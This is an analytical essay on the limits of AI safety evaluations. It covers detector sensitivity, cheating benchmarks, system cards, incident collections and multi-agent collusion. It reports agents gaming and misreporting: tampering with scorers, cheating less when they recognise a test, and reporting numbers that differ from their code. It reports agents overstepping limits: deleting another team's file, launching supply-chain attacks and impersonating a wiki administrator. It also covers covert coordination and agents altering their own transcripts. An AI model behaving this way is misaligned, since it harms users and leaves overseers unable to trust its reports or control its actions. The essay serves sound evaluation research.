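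An evaluator could apply the same idea to AI agents by recording the types of action in each run. An agent that wandered into an unfamiliar program might produce dozens of new types of action in one run, and counting runs rather than actions would keep these from inflating the estimate. But the estimate would cover only failures that involve a new type of action.

### Failures that never enter the count

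No formula can correct for a kind of failure that the detector cannot notice. Suppose a developer tests 10,000 separate teams of agents, one team in 100 coordinates covertly, and the judge misses every case. About 100 teams have coordinated, but the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03%. Correcting for the 55% sensitivity measured on planted collusion raises the bound only to 0.055%, far below the true rate of 1%. If the judge finds other kinds of failure, the Good–Turing estimate for those will fall as testing continues, and the developer may conclude that few surprises remain.

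A different detector might expose the error with little effort. If an expert could recognise the coordination by comparing the agents' actions, checking 300 randomly chosen teams would give a 95% chance of finding at least one case. But the test results can't show how common the coordination is if no available detector can recognise it. A system that can recognise a test may also behave differently during it, so even a perfect detector would bound only the failure rate under test conditions.

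## What do current evaluations leave out?

Most safety benchmarks look for failures that have already been described. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only predefined risks, for example with a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new forms of a known risk. Five take a problem that other machine learning researchers have documented, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, and treat it as a safety risk. Only two look for behaviour that nobody had anticipated. One of these, LLMArena, revealed herding by testing several agents together, which a test of one agent could not have shown.

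The benchmarks also record little about severity. Ziosi and colleagues point out that safety standards define risk by the probability and the severity of harm. Yet 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for their levels. Without such a reason, a reader can't tell whether a 4 on a five-point scale is slightly worse than a 3 or a hundred times worse. Only 72 benchmarks include a statement of which risks they leave out.

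Yu and colleagues suggest combining a benchmark's failure rate with data on how often the tested situation arises in real use. Two systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in risk. They also convert failures into financial losses, and estimate that a medium-sized platform would face liabilities on the order of $10,000 a year. A dollar figure is easier to act on than a pass rate, but it puts all harm back on one scale and depends on the typical losses they assume.

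Some newer instruments record more. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for the same behaviour in its cybersecurity tests and describes the results in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Anthropic audits its models on many dimensions. METR collects real incidents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tests groups of agents in simulated companies.

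| Instrument | Unit of analysis | Is the failure defined in advance? | How it records severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's cheating test | A run | Yes | Cheated or not |
| AISI's cheating monitor | A run, and each action in it | Yes, in general terms | Attempted to cheat or not, and by what method |
| Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 | A transcript | Yes, as a list of dimensions | 1 to 10 on each dimension |
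| METR's incident collection | An incident | In general terms | Two scales, each with four tiers |
| Ma and colleagues' simulated companies | A run of a whole group | Yes, as a rule the group must keep | Separate records of the failure, the final harm and the finished task |

### One rate for each model

Gray Swan's cheating rate counts a run that does real damage the same as a run with a harmless trick. Gray Swan tested 20 models on the same 25 scenarios, drawn from 11 environments, and repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one damaging run, an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team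 was still using.

The test is large enough to separate very different models but too small to measure rare failures. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. That interval is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give, and even 140 runs with no cheating would leave an upper bound of about 2% on the cheating rate. An average also doesn't show whether cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios. A score of 0.8% could come from an agent that cheats in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so readers can check for this.

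Model rankings can change with the choice of environments. Claude Fable 5.2 tied with Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test. But *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a different set of tempting tasks and found that Fable cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus in about 30%. Most of Fable's cheating occurred in two of the environments.

In one environment, peralice added a line to the prompt saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's hardly changed (57% to 53%). The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, a low cheating rate on a recognisable test is weaker evidence about Fable than about older models.

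### How much does the detector miss?

AISI uses an AI monitor to label whole runs and single actions. Every model it tested attempted to cheat at least some of the time. AISI estimated how often the monitor misses an attempt by testing it on attempts that people had already found, and it presents its cheating rates as lower bounds. This is better than treating the monitor as perfect, but AISI doesn't publish the estimate, so readers can't correct the rates for missed attempts. Attempts that people have found are probably also easier to detect than the rest.

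Asking the models doesn't solve the problem. AISI found that when questioned, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. A quick human check can fail too. When peralice first skimmed the runs the grader had flagged, Fable's descriptions of its work made the flags look like false alarms, but the code contained different numbers from those Fable had reported.

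Published rates for similar behaviour differ widely. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites two earlier audits of cybersecurity tests, one that found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and another that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and had each of the 1,518 runs audited. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating.

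Part of the gap comes from the difference in denominators. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks but only 26.1% without cheating, so successful cheating occurred in 15.4% of all runs. That is still about 50 times the 0.3% in the first audit. Newer models or easier internet access could explain some of the difference, although Kouremetis treats the new figure as the true rate that earlier audits missed. Running the earlier detectors on the new transcripts would show how much of the difference comes from these changes.

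Explicit warnings reduced the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own infrastructure. A detector that looked mainly for web searches would therefore have exaggerated the improvement.

Evaluators can check a detector by comparing it with others. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, an AI judge and a check for edited test files with each other and with human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can record whenever an agent takes one. Running a judge on the transcripts from these tasks and counting how many of the recorded shortcuts it flags would measure its sensitivity to that type of cheating, but not to a plan shared between agents.

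### Many dimensions, reported one at a time

A *system card* describes a new model and the tests its developer ran. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with more permissive safeguards. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each dimension. Anthropic reports the share of transcripts that score 6 or more, which means that the internal state affected something the model did.

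Awareness of being tested reached that level in 43% of the transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The card therefore records a possible weakness in its own evidence, which few benchmarks do. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it changed it for better or worse.

Reporting each dimension separately also gives only marginal distributions, which don't show how often high scores occur together. Suppose that 4% of transcripts reached 6 on deception. Anywhere from none to all of these could be among the 43% in which test awareness affected the model's choices. If none were, that would suggest that deception is more common in real use. If all were, the deception might be a response to the test itself. Anthropic could distinguish these cases without new runs by publishing how often each pair of dimensions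 reaches 6 in the same transcript.

Cards also cover tests that are relevant to hidden communication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists chain-of-thought controllability among the card's topics. This is a model's ability to control what its written reasoning looks like, and a model would need some of this ability to encode its reasoning deliberately. But such a test covers one agent at a time, and a model that can't disguise long reasoning might still hide short messages to other agents.

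Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic's limits are unclear. In one biology exercise, no team working with a model has produced a plan that scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and he wants to know what score would have crossed the next risk threshold. If a developer doesn't set a limit in advance, it can decide that any score is acceptable.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also goes beyond a single scale, by considering reversible and irreversible threats separately, distinguishing use inside the company from use outside it, and evaluating the company's own monitoring. It states its conclusions in words rather than numbers. For example, it calls unknown, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere "very unlikely", based on four arguments that each support "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

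Combining weaker arguments into a stronger conclusion is reasonable if they can fail independently. But two of the four arguments rest on experience with earlier models and on the alignment assessment of the current ones. If Anthropic's audits missed the same kind of problem throughout, both arguments could be wrong for the same reason.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than the earlier "very low". Citing the August report, it attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

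### Learning from incidents

An incident collection can include failures that no benchmark was designed to find. By June 2026, METR had collected 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. The collection excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. METR grades each case for *overreach* (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and *deception* (what it did to avoid detection). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent, from ordinary limits on the task to an active investigation.

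This is a useful alternative to grading by damage. An agent that disables a monitor to save a minute has done little harm, but the same action could hide something much worse. METR also keeps the two grades separate. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both, and in five the agent took steps that might have fooled a user who looked closely.

The collection can't give a failure rate, because METR doesn't know how many runs the incidents came from. The mix of sources mostly reflects who publishes. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the cases and an OpenAI blog post supplied three, but this isn't evidence that Anthropic's models misbehave more often. Another 18 came from METR's own tests, where staff chose the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating.

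METR's collection of 44 incidents includes only those that somebody caught, so it would miss an agent that erased the evidence well. Among the 44, METR found no agent that effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence, and it concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. It acknowledges that much more severe cases may have gone unnoticed or unreported. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents altered parts of their own transcripts.

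A smaller concern is that Claude Opus 4.7 placed each case within its tier, and seven of the cases came from that model's own system card. Grading the cases again with a model from another developer would show whether this matters.

Evaluators can turn an incident into a test. After real agents attacked outside targets during cybersecurity tests, including through software that others depend on, AISI used Petri to simulate similar situations. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The comparison is valuable, but the test covers a failure that had already happened.

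### Testing the group

Ma and colleagues evaluate agents as a group. In one of their simulated companies, five kinds of agent can each compensate a dissatisfied customer up to their own limit. Each payment can be permissible while the total exceeds the company's cap per customer. Because the customer is satisfied and each agent completes its task, a test of task success would miss this failure, though it is visible in the payment ledger.

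For every run, they record whether the failure was possible, whether an intermediate check broke down and whether the rule was broken. They also record whether the violation reached the final decision, whether something stopped it first and whether the legitimate task succeeded. They count a case as a failure of interaction only when they have evidence of how the contact between agents contributed, so that they don't blame the group for an error that one agent would have made alone.

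After the researchers remove the labels from the records, an auditing agent looks for failures in them. It can report broken rules other than the one the simulation was built to test. This is one of the few current evaluations that look for failures in a group without describing them first, but each simulation still starts with a rule that somebody chose.

Tests that check each run separately can miss some failures. Suppose a company has five AI purchasing agents, and a human must approve any purchase above $10,000. Each agent places one order a day for 200 days. An evaluator checks all 1,000 orders and finds that each is below the limit, goes to an approved supplier and has an accurate record. The company therefore reports no violations and an upper bound of 0.3% on the violation rate.

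On 20 of those days, however, all five agents ordered from the same supplier. Each bought one part of a machine for $9,000, and the parts together cost $45,000. Over the 200 days, the agents spent $900,000 on machines that no human had approved.

Each agent used this supplier on one day in ten, which is unremarkable. If the five had chosen their days independently, the chance of all five using it on a given day would have been

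$$0.1^5=0.00001,$$

or one day in 100,000. It happened on one day in ten. The coincidence doesn't prove a plan, because the supplier might have held a sale on those days. Five agents doing the same jobs with no means of contact would provide a reference. The missing approvals, though, are a failure either way, and an evaluator could have found them by adding up the orders for each day.

### What the law counts

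California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the damage and its cause. A model must be able to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

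Developers have to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four kinds require actual harm: injury or death after someone tampers with or steals the model's weights, injury or death after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth can apply before anyone is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

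The purchasing agents would almost certainly not count. Their unauthorised spending is less than a thousandth of the $1 billion threshold, and they evaded their user's approval rule, not the developer's monitoring. Covert coordination could qualify through the fourth category if the agents deceived their developer, but somebody would have to show that it made a catastrophe materially more likely, which is hard when the plan has done little damage so far.

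*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. They made some edits under a name that looked identical to the administrator's. Moody says that OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before the public did. Because the impersonation targeted the wiki and nobody appears to have been injured, the law, on a plain reading, would probably not have required a report unless the agents had also misled OpenAI.

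A high reporting threshold makes sense because a regulator who received a report of every incident might overlook the serious ones. METR alone found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests. A narrow additional rule could cover structural failures without flooding the regulator. For example, it could require reports of unauthorised communication between agents when it involves more than a set number of agents or lasts longer than a set time. This would rank incidents by how far the coordination had spread, before anyone could know the damage.

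### Why reports stay simple

A single rate makes models easy to compare, which is a strong argument for using one when failures are common. Faisal reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of Gray Swan's runs, so a buyer choosing between it and GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't need a detailed profile to see the difference. A report with many dimensions also gives a developer more chances to emphasise the favourable ones. The best approach is to publish the simple rate alongside the other measurements.

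Testing groups of agents costs more than testing single agents. To get an upper bound of 1% on a failure that depends on the environment, an evaluator would need to test about 300 independent environments without seeing a failure. With ten agents in each, every model would need 3,000 agent runs. The environments may cost more than the runs, since Gray Swan's test uses only 11 and Ma and colleagues built only five simulated companies. An evaluator with less money can still analyse existing records by group, as in the purchasing case, where all 1,000 orders were already on file.

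Comparing agents that work for different customers requires access to records, which raises privacy concerns and could expose one customer's business to another. Developers also withhold information from evaluators. AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and two of METR's incidents came from companies that shared them only anonymously.

Some structural failures show up in data that is much less sensitive than transcripts. The date, supplier and price of each order would have been enough to find the split purchases. A developer could release similar data on which agents exchanged messages and when. Encoded messages are harder to evaluate this way, because an evaluator has to see the text to measure what a reader can get from it.

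### What a fuller report would state

Five additions to the usual failure rate would let readers judge what a test could have found. For the purchasing agents, with invented results for the extra tests, they might look like this:

| Item | Entry in the report |
|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One day's work by a team of five agents: 200 team-days, containing 1,000 orders |
| Reference behaviour | Five agents with the same jobs and no means of contact all used one supplier on 0 of 200 days |
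| Harm profile | $900,000 spent without approval; the company can return most of the machines; every order has an accurate record |
| Sensitivity on planted cases | The check found 18 of 20 purchases split within one day, and 4 of 20 split across a week |
| Number of independent environments | One company |

According to the fourth entry, the agents may have split more purchases than the check found. The last entry shows that the 200 days of data come from a single purchasing system, so the 10% rate can't be applied to another company.
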